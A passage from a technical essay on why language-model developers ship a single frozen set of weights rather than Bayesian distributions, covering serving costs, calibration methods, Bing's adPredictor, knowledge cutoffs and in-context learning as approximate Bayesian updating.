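One of their examples shows why the two can differ. It has two observations and three candidate models. A generalist gives each observation a probability of 0.3. One specialist gives 0.9 to the first and 0.01 to the second, and the other specialist does the reverse. Bayes's rule favours the generalist, whose likelihood is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, compared with 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 for each specialist. But an equal mix of the two specialists gives each observation a probability of 0.455, which is higher than the generalist's 0.3. The same weakness appeared in the earlier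 case of a fair coin and a learner who allows only θ = 0.2 and θ = 0.8. For these three models, the new objective starts to favour the specialists when α exceeds about 0.56.

They tried the method on three language models with up to 8 billion weights. When they fine-tuned eight adapters on MMLU questions with α = 0, all eight performed alike. With α = 0.8, the adapters specialised, mainly by improving on questions the base model had answered wrongly.

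A second experiment trained ten adapters on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, then measured how often each adapter refused a request. The table shows the variance in refusals between adapters.

| Model | Ordinary requests, α = 0 | Ordinary requests, α = 0.8 | Borderline requests, α = 0 | Borderline requests, α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.054 | 0.118 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.0003 | 0.0001 | 0.045 | 0.096 |
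| Nemotron-3-8B | 0.00001 | 0.00001 | 0.060 | 0.141 |

Disagreement roughly doubled on the borderline requests and stayed low on the ordinary ones, as a developer would want from a warning signal. The adapters also refused more of the borderline requests, 30 percent on average compared with 23 percent for Phi-3-mini.

Cordero-Encinar and colleagues call this disagreement epistemic uncertainty, but it differs from the uncertainty a posterior measures, which usually shrinks with more data. These adapters can keep disagreeing however much data they are trained on, because the objective rewards them for representing conflicts that no single setting of the weights can resolve.

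## Why companies ship one set of weights

Ensembles and distributions over adapters often improve calibration and sometimes improve accuracy, yet language model developers release a single set of weights. Few have explained why. Most of the usual explanations are inferred from costs and experiments, and some are much stronger than others. In the best-documented company decision, Microsoft instead chose an advertising system that kept a distribution over its weights, and its engineers published their reasons.

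### Eight forward passes for every token

A forward pass is one run of a network from input to output. To average over k settings of the weights, a server runs all k networks on the text so far, averages their probabilities for the next token, draws a token and adds it to the text. Each token therefore takes k forward passes instead of one.

This example uses k = 8 and Qwen2.5-7B, counted as 7 billion weights at two bytes each. A forward pass takes about two arithmetic operations per weight. The server also caches intermediate results for earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them, which takes about 57 kilobytes per token for this model. Samplawski and colleagues used adapters for it with 3.8 million weights each, or 15 megabytes at four bytes per weight.

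| | One model | Eight separate models | Eight adapters on one base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory for weights | 14 GB | 112 GB | 14.1 GB |
| Operations per token | 14 billion | 112 billion | at least 112 billion |
| Cache for 32,768 tokens | 1.9 GB | 15 GB | 15 GB |

Sharing a base model among eight adapters saves nearly all of the extra memory for weights, but none of the extra arithmetic. Each adapter changes the network's activations, so the later layers have to process the text separately for each one. The cache grows eightfold for the same reason. A chip with 80 GB of memory has room for about 35 conversations of this length with one model, but only four with eight adapters.

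Making the random part of the model smaller doesn't reduce the time needed to average predictions. ScalaBL puts a distribution on only about a thousand numbers, but Samplawski and colleagues acknowledge that averaging its predictions takes as long as with BLoB. They used ten samples for both.

Running eight adapters can make the user wait less than eight times as long. A chip generating text for one person spends much of its time reading weights from memory, and one read of the base model can serve all eight adapters. But on a busy server, each read already serves many users, so the extra passes take capacity from other customers.

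Sharing a base also makes the samples less varied. In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) trained small models that shared part of their training before continuing separately. The longer the shared part, the less the finished models disagreed, and the decline followed a power law. They conclude that ensembles of adapters miss much of the disagreement that separate training runs would produce.

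One way to avoid most of the serving cost is to draw one of the eight settings at random for each request and use it for the whole response. This takes only one pass per token, and if the settings are posterior samples, the response is a valid draw from the Bayesian model average. But a single response doesn't show whether the other seven settings would have disagreed, so the user gets no measure of uncertainty. Accuracy usually doesn't improve either.

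The other way is distillation, in which a developer trains one network to imitate the averaged predictions of several. Kim and colleagues distilled an ensemble into a student one eighth of its size, and the student kept 83 percent of the improvement in loss. *Dist2ill* (2025) describes the repeated passes as an obstacle to deploying Bayesian language models, and trains a single student to reproduce a Bayesian teacher's uncertainty in one pass. Distillation and the accuracy of the IVON mean both suggest that a single set of weights can keep some of the benefit of a distribution.

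Serving cost is therefore a good reason not to run eight networks for every customer, but it doesn't explain why a developer would avoid Bayesian methods during training.

### A larger model for the same compute

Eight passes through a network of 7 billion weights take about as much arithmetic as one pass through a network of 56 billion. A company that can afford the eight passes can usually afford the larger network instead, so the fair comparison is between those two options.

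The results of Samplawski and colleagues allow this kind of comparison, although they did not set out to make one. The table shows averages over their six sets of multiple-choice questions.

| Model | Weights processed per token | Accuracy | ECE | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, one ordinary adapter | 7 billion | 87.9% | 0.101 | 0.88 |
| 7B, BLoB with ten samples | 70 billion | 88.0% | 0.037 | 0.29 |
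| 32B, one ordinary adapter | 32 billion | 93.1% | 0.051 | 0.38 |

The larger model used less than half as much arithmetic per token as the averaged one and answered about five more questions per hundred correctly. The averaged model was better calibrated and had a lower loss. A company whose product depends on correct answers would choose the larger model, and could then try to fix the model's calibration with temperature scaling, which takes almost no compute.

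Ravanbakhsh and colleagues compared ensembles with single larger models that had the same total number of weights and the same training compute. Most of the ensembles had a higher loss than the single models, but the gap narrowed as the models grew.

They explain the narrowing by splitting a typical member's avoidable loss into a visible part, which averaging removes, and an invisible part, which all the members share. In one family of public models, a tenfold increase in size reduced the visible part by about 31 percent and the invisible part by about 42 percent, so disagreement among members made up a larger share of the remaining avoidable loss. Extrapolating this trend to the largest commercial models is risky because it depends on an estimate of the lowest loss any model could reach.

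When text is scarce, averaging several networks can work better than training one larger network. Yang and colleagues found this when they compared four networks with one of twice the width. Their theory predicts that averaging starts to matter once the best model size for a single pass through the data is comparable to the size of the dataset. Until then, the usual advice to train a bigger model on more text still works.

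In *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026) worked with 100 million tokens and fitted rules for choosing training settings and for dividing compute between larger models and more models. The rules held at budgets up to 12 times larger than those used to fit them. Their recipe lowered perplexity by 14 percent compared with earlier recipes, and it kept improving as they added compute through ensembling. The 14 percent reduction comes from better training settings as well as ensembling.

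This reason is strong while new text is plentiful and weakens as developers repeat their data. Even then, they could train an ensemble, distill it into one network and ship that.

### More answers from the same weights

A company can also use the extra compute for longer reasoning or for several attempts at the same question. Repeated attempts need only one set of weights, and the company can reserve the extra attempts for hard questions.

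*Best-of-∞* (2025) studies majority voting, in which a model answers a question many times and the most common answer is used. The paper calculates the accuracy that voting would reach with unlimited attempts and finds that about 80 attempts usually come close. On the 30 problems of AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition, the accuracy with unlimited attempts was 90.0 percent for the best single model and 93.3 percent for a weighted mixture of five different models, a difference of one problem.

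The gain is small, but it shows a limit of voting within one model. On three of the 30 problems, the best model's most common answer was wrong, so more attempts would only have made that answer more likely to win. A different model can help because it makes different mistakes.

How a model uses its extra tokens also matters. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) compares repeated sampling with Self-Refine and Reflexion, two methods in which a model criticises and revises its own work. When the methods used the same number of tokens, repeated sampling did better for models with 1.5 to 7 billion weights.

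None of these experiments compares eight draws of the weights with eight answers from one set of weights, though an operator with a fixed compute budget has to choose between them. Generating more answers is plausibly the better use of compute, especially for problems with checkable solutions, but the evidence is indirect.

### Tools built around one file

The engineering argument is mostly an inference from how companies serve models. It has four parts:

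- **Quantisation** stores each weight in fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 4 shrinks a model of 7 billion weights from 14 gigabytes to 3.5. A diagonal Gaussian adds a variance for every weight, which would double the original file to 28 gigabytes.
- **Caching** saves work when many requests begin with the same instructions. The server processes those instructions once and reuses the result, but the result is valid only for the weights that produced it.
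- **Debugging** usually starts with reproducing the fault. If the server draws new weights for each request, an engineer also has to know which weights it drew.
- **Release tests** cover a particular model. If one draw in a thousand gave dangerous answers, a test of eight draws would miss the problem 99 percent of the time.

Most of these engineering problems arise only when a server keeps drawing new weights. A company could instead draw eight sets of weights once, test them together and ship them as a fixed bundle. It would need eight quantised files and eight caches, but it could reproduce every fault, and no untested draw would reach a customer. The main remaining objection to a fixed bundle is its cost.

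### Priors that are hard to defend

Weight decay already acts as a kind of prior in ordinary training. Developers choose its strength by trial and error, and they aren't expected to show that it reflects what they believe about the weights. So the difficulty of justifying a prior can't be the whole reason for using a point estimate.

The prior matters more for a posterior, because it determines the reported uncertainty wherever the data provide no information. In the earlier regression example with two weights, the exact variance of the prediction at the unfamiliar input (1, −1) was 2. Doubling the prior variance of each weight would raise that figure to 4 without changing the prediction, so a company that showed customers the larger error bar would be reporting its own assumption.

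Theodore Papamarkou and 24 co-authors discuss the problem in *Position*, a 2024 defence of Bayesian deep learning. They point out that the prior over functions is what matters, and that a network's architecture already gives that prior some useful structure. For instance, an image network can treat an object in much the same way wherever it appears in the picture. Researchers can also state priors directly over functions, but some ways of doing this make the variational objective ill-defined, and others need approximations that take a lot of computation.

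Bayesian researchers disagree about whether this is solvable. Fortuin and colleagues report a debate on it at the seminar in Dagstuhl, Germany, where Aitchison presented the one-epoch argument. One side said that experts could supply knowledge about functions, and that priors are especially important for unfamiliar inputs. The other side replied that a network's weights don't mean anything in themselves.

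I think this reason explains company practice less well than cost does. Developers routinely adopt settings they can't justify from first principles if those settings improve test results. But test results are weak evidence of performance on unfamiliar inputs, where the choice of prior matters most.

### Uncertainty from a single model

A company can get some measure of uncertainty without a posterior. The four common methods all start from the outputs of one set of weights, so they can miss errors that those weights make consistently.

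Temperature scaling divides the scores for every question by the same number. Suppose a model answers a group of two-option questions with 88 percent confidence but is right only 73 percent of the time. Dividing the scores by 2 lowers its confidence to 73 percent, so the group as a whole is now well calibrated. But if half the questions were on a familiar topic, where the model was right 96 percent of the time, and half were on an unfamiliar one, where it was right 50 percent of the time, temperature scaling would still assign 73 percent confidence to both halves.

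For open-ended questions, Nakkiran and colleagues measured agreement among sampled answers, also known as self-consistency. To estimate this over a whole subject with a fixed number of model calls, *Estimating the Self-Consistency of LLMs* (2025) recommends using roughly as many questions as calls per question. For example, 10,000 calls would cover 100 questions with 100 calls each.

Comparing repeated answers from one model works when the model's uncertainty makes those answers vary. If the model learned a wrong birthday and gives that date 95 percent probability, about 19 of 20 answers will repeat the error. More answers would only help estimate that probability more precisely. An ensemble of separately trained networks is more likely to expose the mistake, unless every network learned it from the same text.

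Asking a model to state its confidence is the easiest method. Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, asked eleven models 400 questions about population statistics, such as how many Germans are extremely conscientious or how common smoking was in an American health survey. Each model gave an estimate and an interval that should contain the true value 95 percent of the time. The intervals contained it only 9 to 44 percent of the time.

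Larger models did better, with Claude Opus 4.5 reaching 42.6 percent coverage and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 reaching 9.5 percent. More reasoning effort widened the intervals but didn't consistently improve coverage or accuracy. Part of the problem was that the models shared a tendency to guess low on health questions, where the median prediction was 18 percent and the median true value was 40 percent.

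Conformal prediction repairs such intervals by measuring how wrong the model has been. Hobor and colleagues did it in four steps:

1. Set aside 30 percent of the questions whose true values are known.
2. For each of these, divide the size of the error by the width of the stated interval.
3. Find a multiple that is large enough to cover 95 percent of such errors, with a small correction for the limited sample.
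4. For each new question, extend the interval by that multiple of its stated width on both sides of the estimate.

With 30 calibration questions, the correction in step 3 makes the required multiple equal to the largest of the 30 ratios, so the worst miss sets the width of every new interval. Suppose that ratio is 6 and a model estimates 18 percent with a stated range of 16 to 20. The stated range is 4 points wide, so the new interval extends 24 points either way. Cut off at zero, it runs from 0 to 42 percent.

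Coverage rose close to 95 percent in most of the tests, but the estimates were still as wrong as before, and the adjusted intervals can be too wide to be useful. The guarantee is an average over many questions, so coverage can still be poor on a particular topic. It also requires exchangeability, meaning that the calibration questions and the new ones must be like draws from the same pool, in no special order. If users start asking about a subject that the calibration set didn't cover, the guarantee no longer applies.

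Temperature scaling and conformal prediction still give companies much of what they need. When most questions resemble those in the calibration set, either method can correct average overconfidence with very little extra computation. Both give much less protection to customers who rely on the model for unfamiliar questions.

### The reply from Bayesian researchers

Papamarkou and colleagues concede that if measuring uncertainty takes more compute than point estimation, spending the extra compute on better predictions "might be a more prudent option". They add that running an ensemble in parallel doesn't solve this problem, because even leading companies struggle to get enough chips to train one large model.

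Advocates of Bayesian deep learning argue that it can be made to need less computation and memory, and that accuracy is too narrow a target. They cite a design for Bayesian neural networks that needs as little as a quarter of the parameters of an ordinary network, and methods that build an approximate posterior from the path of normal training with almost no extra computation. They also suggest putting distributions on only part of a network, as adapter methods now do. They say Bayesian methods help with small datasets, experiments in which each measurement is expensive, and decisions that a system should pass to a human when it is unsure.

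In an example from January 2024, two chatbots were asked whether a molecule written in a standard chemical notation was "osmium tetroxide." It was sulfuric acid. Both chatbots said yes, Bing Chat with a stated confidence of 100 percent and Llama-2-70B with 90 percent. These are serious failures, but the example doesn't show that a posterior over the weights would have prevented them. The stated percentages are generated text, and later training can make them better or worse.

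"Bayesian Deep Learning is Needed in the Age of Large-Scale AI" (2024) concedes that Bayesian work on large models needs more convincing applications. Laurence Aitchison, one of its authors, argued later that year that pretraining doesn't need Bayesian methods. The two positions are compatible because much of the paper's case for using Bayesian methods in large models concerns small datasets, personal data and fine-tuning.

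At Dagstuhl, participants debated the motion "Bayes is useless if we cannot scale to LLMs". Those in favour said that language models now dominate machine learning, and that a method that can't handle them will lose relevance. Those against answered that many important problems, such as clinical trials and scientific experiments, have little data, and that Bayesian theory also guides decisions. Some participants suggested using language models to supply priors for smaller Bayesian models.

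A more fundamental debate was whether Bayes's theorem is "broken" for large models. Critics said the theorem concerns beliefs about things in the world, and that a weight inside a network isn't such a thing. Defenders said the theorem applies to models of any size and blamed the failures on poor implementations. Fortuin and colleagues report no consensus.

The opponents in the scaling debate make a good case that Bayesian methods are useful, but their case gives a language-model company little reason to adopt them. The strongest commercial argument at the seminar was that Bayesian methods allow a model to be updated without complete retraining. The working groups called this benefit critical and unique, while admitting that other methods can sometimes measure uncertainty.

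Yingzhen Li, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, told the seminar that Bayesian neural networks will not always need more computing resources than ordinary ones. Li described some that, in theory, need less memory and fewer operations. The remaining problem is making them run faster on current chips.

### The click predictor that kept its variances

Microsoft's predictor for its search engine, Bing, met this commercial test. Graepel, Quiñonero Candela and colleagues (2010), in *Web-Scale Bayesian Click-Through Rate Prediction for Sponsored Search Advertising*, describe adPredictor, which estimated the probability that a user would click on an advertisement. Managers had held an internal competition for the most accurate and scalable predictor. The system tied for first place, won the next competition on accuracy, and had replaced Bing's old predictor by the summer of 2009. It then handled all of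 the search engine's sponsored results, at tens of millions of impressions an hour. (An impression is one showing of an ad to one user.)

The probabilities affected revenue directly. Bing ranked ads by the advertiser's bid times the predicted chance of a click. *Click Prediction with adPredictor at Microsoft Advertising* (Quiñonero Candela, Graepel and colleagues, 2010) gives an example in which one advertiser bids $1.00 with a 10 percent chance of a click and another bids $2.00 with a 4 percent chance. The first ad is worth $0.10 per impression and the second $0.08, so the first advertiser gets the top position and pays just enough per click to match the second, which is $0.08/0.10 = $0.80. A prediction of 7 percent for the first ad would have reversed the order.

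The model has a weight for every value of every feature, such as each individual ad, each position on the page and each type of keyword match. Only a few dozen of these weights are active for a given impression. The model adds them up and computes

p(click | w) = Φ( Σ wᵢ / β )

where Φ is the cumulative Gaussian distribution, which turns any number into a probability, and β sets how noisy clicks are. For each weight the system stores a mean μᵢ and a variance σᵢ². Averaging over all possible values of the weights then gives

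p(click) = Φ( Σ μᵢ / √(β² + Σ σᵢ²) )

The server computed a full Bayesian model average under the stored distribution without sampling. A sum of independent Gaussian variables is also Gaussian, so the integral over dozens of weights reduces to a single known function. The server read two numbers per active weight instead of one and did a little extra addition, which let it respond within the required 100 milliseconds.

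The update is nearly as cheap. Let s² = β² + Σ σᵢ², let y be 1 for a click and −1 for no click, and let t = y Σ μᵢ / s. Each active weight then changes by

μᵢ ← μᵢ + y (σᵢ²/s) v

σᵢ² ← σᵢ² × [ 1 − (σᵢ²/s²) v (v + t) ]

where v is the Gaussian density at t divided by Φ(t). A weight with a large variance moves a long way and a well-known one hardly moves, so the variance acts as a separate learning rate for each weight.

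For example, if two active weights each have mean 0 and variance 1, and β is 1, the first forecast is 0.5. After a click, both means rise to 0.46, both variances fall to 0.79, and the forecast for the same ad becomes 0.717, compared with 0.732 under exact updating. The small error arises because a click gives information about the sum of the weights, which makes them depend on each other, and the system discards that dependence after each update.

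Bing also had a use for the variances that a chatbot company may not have. When a system uses its predictions to choose which ads to show, those choices also determine which ads it collects data on. Quiñonero Candela and colleagues compare an ad with 3 clicks from 12 impressions and one with 30 clicks from 100. The second has the higher average, 30 percent against 25, so a system with only point estimates would keep showing it. But with a uniform prior on each click rate, there are about two chances in five that the first ad is better. Storing the variances lets the system account for that possibility, which could make it worthwhile to show the first ad a few more times.

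Once a neural network has a hidden layer, its average prediction over uncertain weights has no simple formula. Passing a Gaussian quantity through max(0, z) gives a non-Gaussian result, which the next layer multiplies by weights that are also uncertain. The developer must therefore either draw samples or approximate again at every layer.

Tencent, a Chinese internet company, took the second route in its advertising system. *PBODL* describes a neural network that keeps Gaussian beliefs about its weights and updates them with a Gaussian approximation as it processes each example. In tests on public and company data, it predicted clicks better than several common online-learning models, including adPredictor. Keeping a distribution in production therefore did not require a linear model, though a linear model made this much easier.

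## What happens while the weights are frozen

Microsoft's adPredictor kept a distribution over its weights and revised it as clicks came in. Language model developers usually do neither. They keep one setting of the weights and leave it alone after release. These are separate choices, and all four combinations are possible:

| | Keeps updating | Frozen after release |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution over weights | adPredictor | A Bayesian adapter, such as BLoB, trained once and shipped |
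| One setting of the weights | A running average of coin tosses | Nearly all language models |

According to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), the vast majority of providers don't change a version's weights after its release date.

A stored posterior can go out of date if it isn't updated with new data. A learner whose posterior for a coin's probability of heads was Beta(400,100) in January, and who then stopped watching, still forecasts heads with probability 0.8 in December, even if the coin has changed since. Conversely, a company could retrain a point estimate every hour and still have no record of how uncertain that estimate is.

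### The same forecast with newer data

Let D₁ be the training data and D₂ everything observed since training ended. The frozen and updated forecasts are

frozen: p(y | x, D₁) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D₁) dw

updated: p(y | x, D₁, D₂) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D₁, D₂) dw

An ordinary language model approximates the frozen forecast with a single setting of the weights. Bayes's rule gives the gap between the two forecasts:

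updated − frozen = Cov( p(y | x, w), p(D₂ | w) / p(D₂ | D₁) )

where the covariance is over the posterior from the old data. The forecasts part when the settings that predicted the new data well also give a different answer to the question at hand. They stay together if the new data have no bearing on the question, or if the old data had already settled it. For the coin, three further heads raise the forecast from 0.8 to 0.875 if the learner had seen only three tosses, but from 0.800 to 0.801 if the learner had seen 498.

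This calculation assumes that one fixed w describes both the old data and the new, but facts can change. Suppose someone swaps the coin for one that lands heads 20 percent of the time, and the next 100 tosses include 20 heads. A learner who started from Beta(400,100) and still assumes a single coin forecasts 420/600 = 0.70. Exact updating helps little here because the old tosses count as much as the new ones, so the learner needs a model in which the coin can change.

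Under such a model, the learner would also become less certain as time passes without data. Suppose the coin's log-odds drift at random, with a variance of 0.01 a month. After the 498 tosses, the 95 percent range for the probability of heads is about 76 to 83 percent. After a year without observations, it should be 66 to 89 percent. A frozen network can't widen its forecasts like this unless its input indicates how much time has passed and it has learned to use that information.

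### Stated and effective cutoffs

Developers publish a knowledge cutoff for most models, roughly the date their training data end. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* page lists January 2026 as both the "reliable knowledge" cutoff and the "training data" cutoff. Anthropic released the model on June 9, 2026 and promises not to retire it for at least a year, so its training data were five months old at release and will be about 17 months old at the earliest retirement date. A newer release doesn't always have newer data. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives January 2026 for Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.

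*LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) tested models' training cutoff dates by asking the models about news events. A language model drafted about 8,400 questions from news reports published between 2021 and 2025. The researchers checked them by hand and kept 1,713 about unpredictable events, roughly seven for each week. The same language model then scored each tested model's answers from 0 to 2 for agreement with the correct ones, and an algorithm searched for dates at which a tested model's average score fell abruptly.

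| Model | Declared cutoff | Detected drops | Score before the first drop | Refusals after the last drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | November 2024, January 2025 | 1.67 | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | February 2023, December 2024 | 1.25 | 95% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2023 | 0.72 | 32% |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | August 2024 | February 2023, May 2024 | 1.11 | 46% |

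GPT-OSS-120B's reliable knowledge ended about ten months before its declared cutoff. The model declined only a third of the questions about later events and guessed at the rest. Asking a model for its cutoff didn't help. Grok-4 gave a date a year too early, and GPT-OSS-120B gave a date two years before the detected drop in its knowledge.

The early drop for Claude Sonnet 4 is harder to interpret. On questions about events in February 2023, its score fell from 1.25 to 0.93, but its refusals also rose from 29 to 47 percent, so some of the fall could come from training the model to decline questions about recent events. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the main training data ended in early 2023 and that Anthropic added selected later material.

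Training data also contains less text about recent events, because people keep writing about an event for years. *LibEvoBench* (2026) found this effect in programming by testing models on software libraries whose functions change between versions. Scores fell by 4.8 points across versions released before a model's cutoff, and by another 8.3 points for versions released after it. Scores on unchanged functions stayed flat. The paper attributes the decline to how much code used each version by the time of training, which can explain the 4.8-point drop. But the larger drop came after the cutoff, so the cutoff date matters too.

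A model's stated cutoff can also be too early. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* notes that a model's knowledge may extend a few months past that date. This is a problem for researchers who test forecasting on events they assume the model has never seen.

### Models that dispute the date

In November 2025, a day before Google released Gemini 3, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried it without an internet connection. The model denied that the year was 2025, according to Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* (2025). Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* reports that the model's training data ran only through 2024, and that its replies accused Karpathy of trickery until it gained access to current information. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* reports that, when asked to edit nonfiction about recent AI news,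 the model treated the text in its reasoning as "a purely fictional scenario".

These are anecdotes, but the behaviour has a plausible statistical cause. In text written up to 2024, nearly every passage set in late 2025 is fiction or a forecast. A good predictor of that text should therefore start with a high probability that a new passage set in late 2025 is also fiction or a forecast.

Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) ran a more systematic test in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*. They gave models prompts such as "In 1960 there", varying the year, and compared the probabilities of past-tense verbs such as "was" with those of present and future ones such as "is" and "will". The first year for which the past tense is less likely is the current year implied by the model's grammar. Across 13 pretrained models, this year was within 0.85 years of the training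 cutoff on average.

They then tried to change the year the model assumed. Stating a different year in the prompt changed the model's answer to a direct question about the date in 94.6 percent of cases, but changed the year implied by its verb tense in only 1.7 percent. Fine-tuning on text with shifted years made the tense match those years in one model out of eight. So a developer who puts today's date in the prompt can't assume that all of the model's date-dependent behavior will change to match.

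### New facts that go unused

A model trained on newer data may still give outdated answers. On July 1, 2025, Vietnam reduced its 63 provinces to 34 and abolished its districts, which put thousands of places in a different province. Phan and Nguyen (2026), in *ViAdminShift*, asked 67 models which province various old addresses belong to. At least 20 of the models had learned about the reform, meaning that they named the new province for at least half of the addresses when the question mentioned the reform.

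When the question didn't mention it, 14 of those 20 models gave only the new province at most 11 percent of the time. Excluding one model whose prompt template supplies the date, Claude Opus 5.5 did best, at 52 percent. Adding "as of" and a recent month to the question often fixed this, and brought six models to 100 percent.

Some of these old answers are defensible, because a question that names an abolished district could be about the old map. Phan and Nguyen tested this by asking about places whose names exist under both systems, without naming an old district. Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 then mostly gave the new province first, but a DeepSeek model still gave the old one for 82 percent of the names. Ambiguity therefore explains only some models' answers.

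The position of the date mattered as well. When Phan and Nguyen put today's date in the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the model, and turned off step-by-step reasoning, 10 of 12 models still gave only the old province for 68 to 100 percent of addresses. When the question itself included "as of" and reasoning was on, seven of eight models never gave only the old province.

Phan and Nguyen suggest that older text about the provinces may outweigh the newer text, although they did not measure the training data. If so, the problem is the same as with the swapped coin. An exact Bayesian learner that assumed the map never changed would also favour the old answer after seeing the new documents.

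### Why developers want a fixed model

A frozen model becomes outdated, but a developer can test it. Evaluations take days or weeks, and their results apply to the weights the developer tested. If the weights changed every hour, the model would go through 168 versions during a week of testing, and the results would describe a version no longer in use.

Freezing also limits the harm from bad input. Suppose a coin forecaster with a Beta(400,100) posterior updates on reports from the public, and someone sends 1,000 false tails. The posterior becomes Beta(400,1100), and the forecast probability of heads falls from 0.8 to 0.27 for every user. If the forecaster were frozen, the false reports could affect only the sender's own conversation.

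A frozen release is also easy to roll back, because the operator can reload the previous file. An operator who updates a model continuously can also save copies, but restoring one discards the good updates made after it. An exact posterior would let the operator keep those updates. Once the 1,000 false tails are identified, subtracting them from the second count restores the correct posterior, whereas a network trained by gradient descent has no such count.

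These are good arguments, but a model's behaviour can change while its weights stay fixed. Muse-Glimmer-30B, one of the models in the Vietnamese test, has a prompt template that states its knowledge cutoff and the current date. When Phan and Nguyen removed that part of the template, the model gave only the new province for 9 percent of old addresses, down from 55 percent. A release test therefore applies to the weights together with the prompts and tools that the testers used.

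### Writing updates inside the rounding error

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *In-Cell Learning* that the main drawback of updating a deployed model is the loss of certification, not the computing time. A released model accumulates benchmark reports, security reviews, integration tests and sometimes an outside sign-off, all for one exact file. Fine-tuning produces a different file, so the developer has to start the process again.

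They propose using the gaps that rounding leaves. A 4-bit model stores each weight as one of 16 codes, together with a scale that a block of weights shares. Suppose three neighbouring codes stand for 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Every value between 0.15 and 0.25 rounds to the code for 0.2, so an update can move the weight anywhere in that interval without changing the stored code. The method trains

W = Ŵ + M × tanh( s × BAᵀ )

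where Ŵ holds the released weights, M is how far each weight can move before it reaches the edge of its interval, less a 1 percent safety margin, and A and B are thin matrices like those of a LoRA adapter. The constant s sets the slope. Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, no amount of training can push a weight out of its interval, apart from numerical error. (In two long sequences of updates, one weight in 1.4 billion did get out.)

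The developer ships the update as a separate file. For a model with 27 billion weights, the file takes up 0.1 to 0.4 gigabytes, compared with 12.2 gigabytes for the unchanged codes. Deleting the file restores the released model exactly. On published 4-bit versions of Qwen3 and Gemma models, the method added 83 to 99 percent of a set of real facts.

This solves the rollback problem but not the testing problem. Liu and colleagues say that the release's validation does not carry over to the updated model, because the updated model computes a different function. In one cycle of six updates, the score on HellaSwag, a commonsense test, fell by 13.7 points. It fell by 8.2 points after the first update alone, when every stored code still matched the release. A regulator who had approved the original would have good reason to ask for new tests.

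Each update also uses up some of the room left for later ones, so the developer must eventually round the weights again and issue a new file. Nobody has yet built software that runs the updated model as efficiently as the plain 4-bit one.

### Evidence in the context window

A frozen model can still respond to new information in its context window, the stretch of text it can process at one time. The window holds the user's messages, retrieved documents and the model's earlier output. Adding a context c changes the forecast from p(y | x, ŵ) to p(y | x, c, ŵ), while the weights ŵ stay the same.

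Language models can pick up a task from a few examples in the context, which researchers call in-context learning. An influential account, which Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, trace to work by Xie and colleagues in 2022, treats this as Bayesian updating over a hidden task z:

p(y | c) = ∫ p(y | c, z) p(z | c) dz

The coin example shows why ordinary training might produce this. Suppose a network is trained on millions of short sequences of tosses, each from a different coin whose probability of heads is drawn from a uniform distribution. After three heads, the forecast with the lowest expected loss is 0.8, the Bayesian model average. A network that has learned to predict these sequences well must output about 0.8, even though it has one setting of its weights.

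So a network with a point estimate of its weights can compute a Bayesian average over something else, in this case the bias of the coin in the current sequence. This average doesn't include uncertainty about the network's own weights, so it doesn't measure whether the network learned someone's birthday correctly.

### Two tests of exact updating

When the order of examples carries no information, exact Bayesian updating has two properties that researchers can check from a model's outputs alone. One is exchangeability, which means the forecast must be the same whatever order the examples come in. For a coin with a uniform prior on its bias, seeing two heads and a tail in any order should give a 0.6 probability of heads on the next flip.

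The other is the martingale property. The current forecast must equal the average of the possible next forecasts, weighted by how likely each is. After three heads the forecast is 0.8. Another head would raise it to 5/6 and a tail would lower it to 4/6, and

0.8 × 5/6 + 0.2 × 4/6 = 0.8

An exact updater can't expect its forecast to move in a particular direction, because it would already have moved there.

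A learner's forecasts can have the martingale property and still depend on the order of the results. For example, a rule that moves the forecast probability of heads halfway towards each result has the martingale property, but starting from 0.5, it gives 0.375 after a head then a tail and 0.625 after a tail then a head.

Language models generally fail both tests. Chlon and colleagues accept that 2024 work by Falck, Wang and Holmes, and by Jesson, Beltran-Vélez and Blei, rules out exact Bayesian updating. But they argue that the size of the failure matters more than its existence. If the exact forecast is 0.5 and a model gives 0.47 or 0.53 depending on the order of the data, it fails the exchangeability test, but the error raises its average log loss by only 0.0026 bits per prediction.

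They measured the cost for Qwen2.5-7B on problems with a known exact answer. In the table, distance is a KL divergence in bits. The point-estimate forecast uses maximum likelihood for the coin and least squares for the line. The coin figures use forecasts averaged over several orders.

| Task | Examples in context | Distance from exact Bayesian forecast | Distance from point-estimate forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
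| Coin tosses | 4 | 0.011 | 0.145 |
| Coin tosses | 256 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Fitting a line | 4 | 0.774 | 1.427 |
| Fitting a line | 16 | 0.473 | 0.625 |

The results for 256 tosses don't show whether the model is closer to the Bayesian or the maximum-likelihood forecast, because the two are almost the same by then. With four tosses, the model is clearly closer to the Bayesian forecast. It is also closer to the Bayesian forecast when fitting a line, but its error there is large, at 0.774 bits, or about three quarters of the information in a fair coin toss. It is fair to say that the model is closer to Bayes than to a point estimate on both tasks, but that it is close to Bayes only for the coin.

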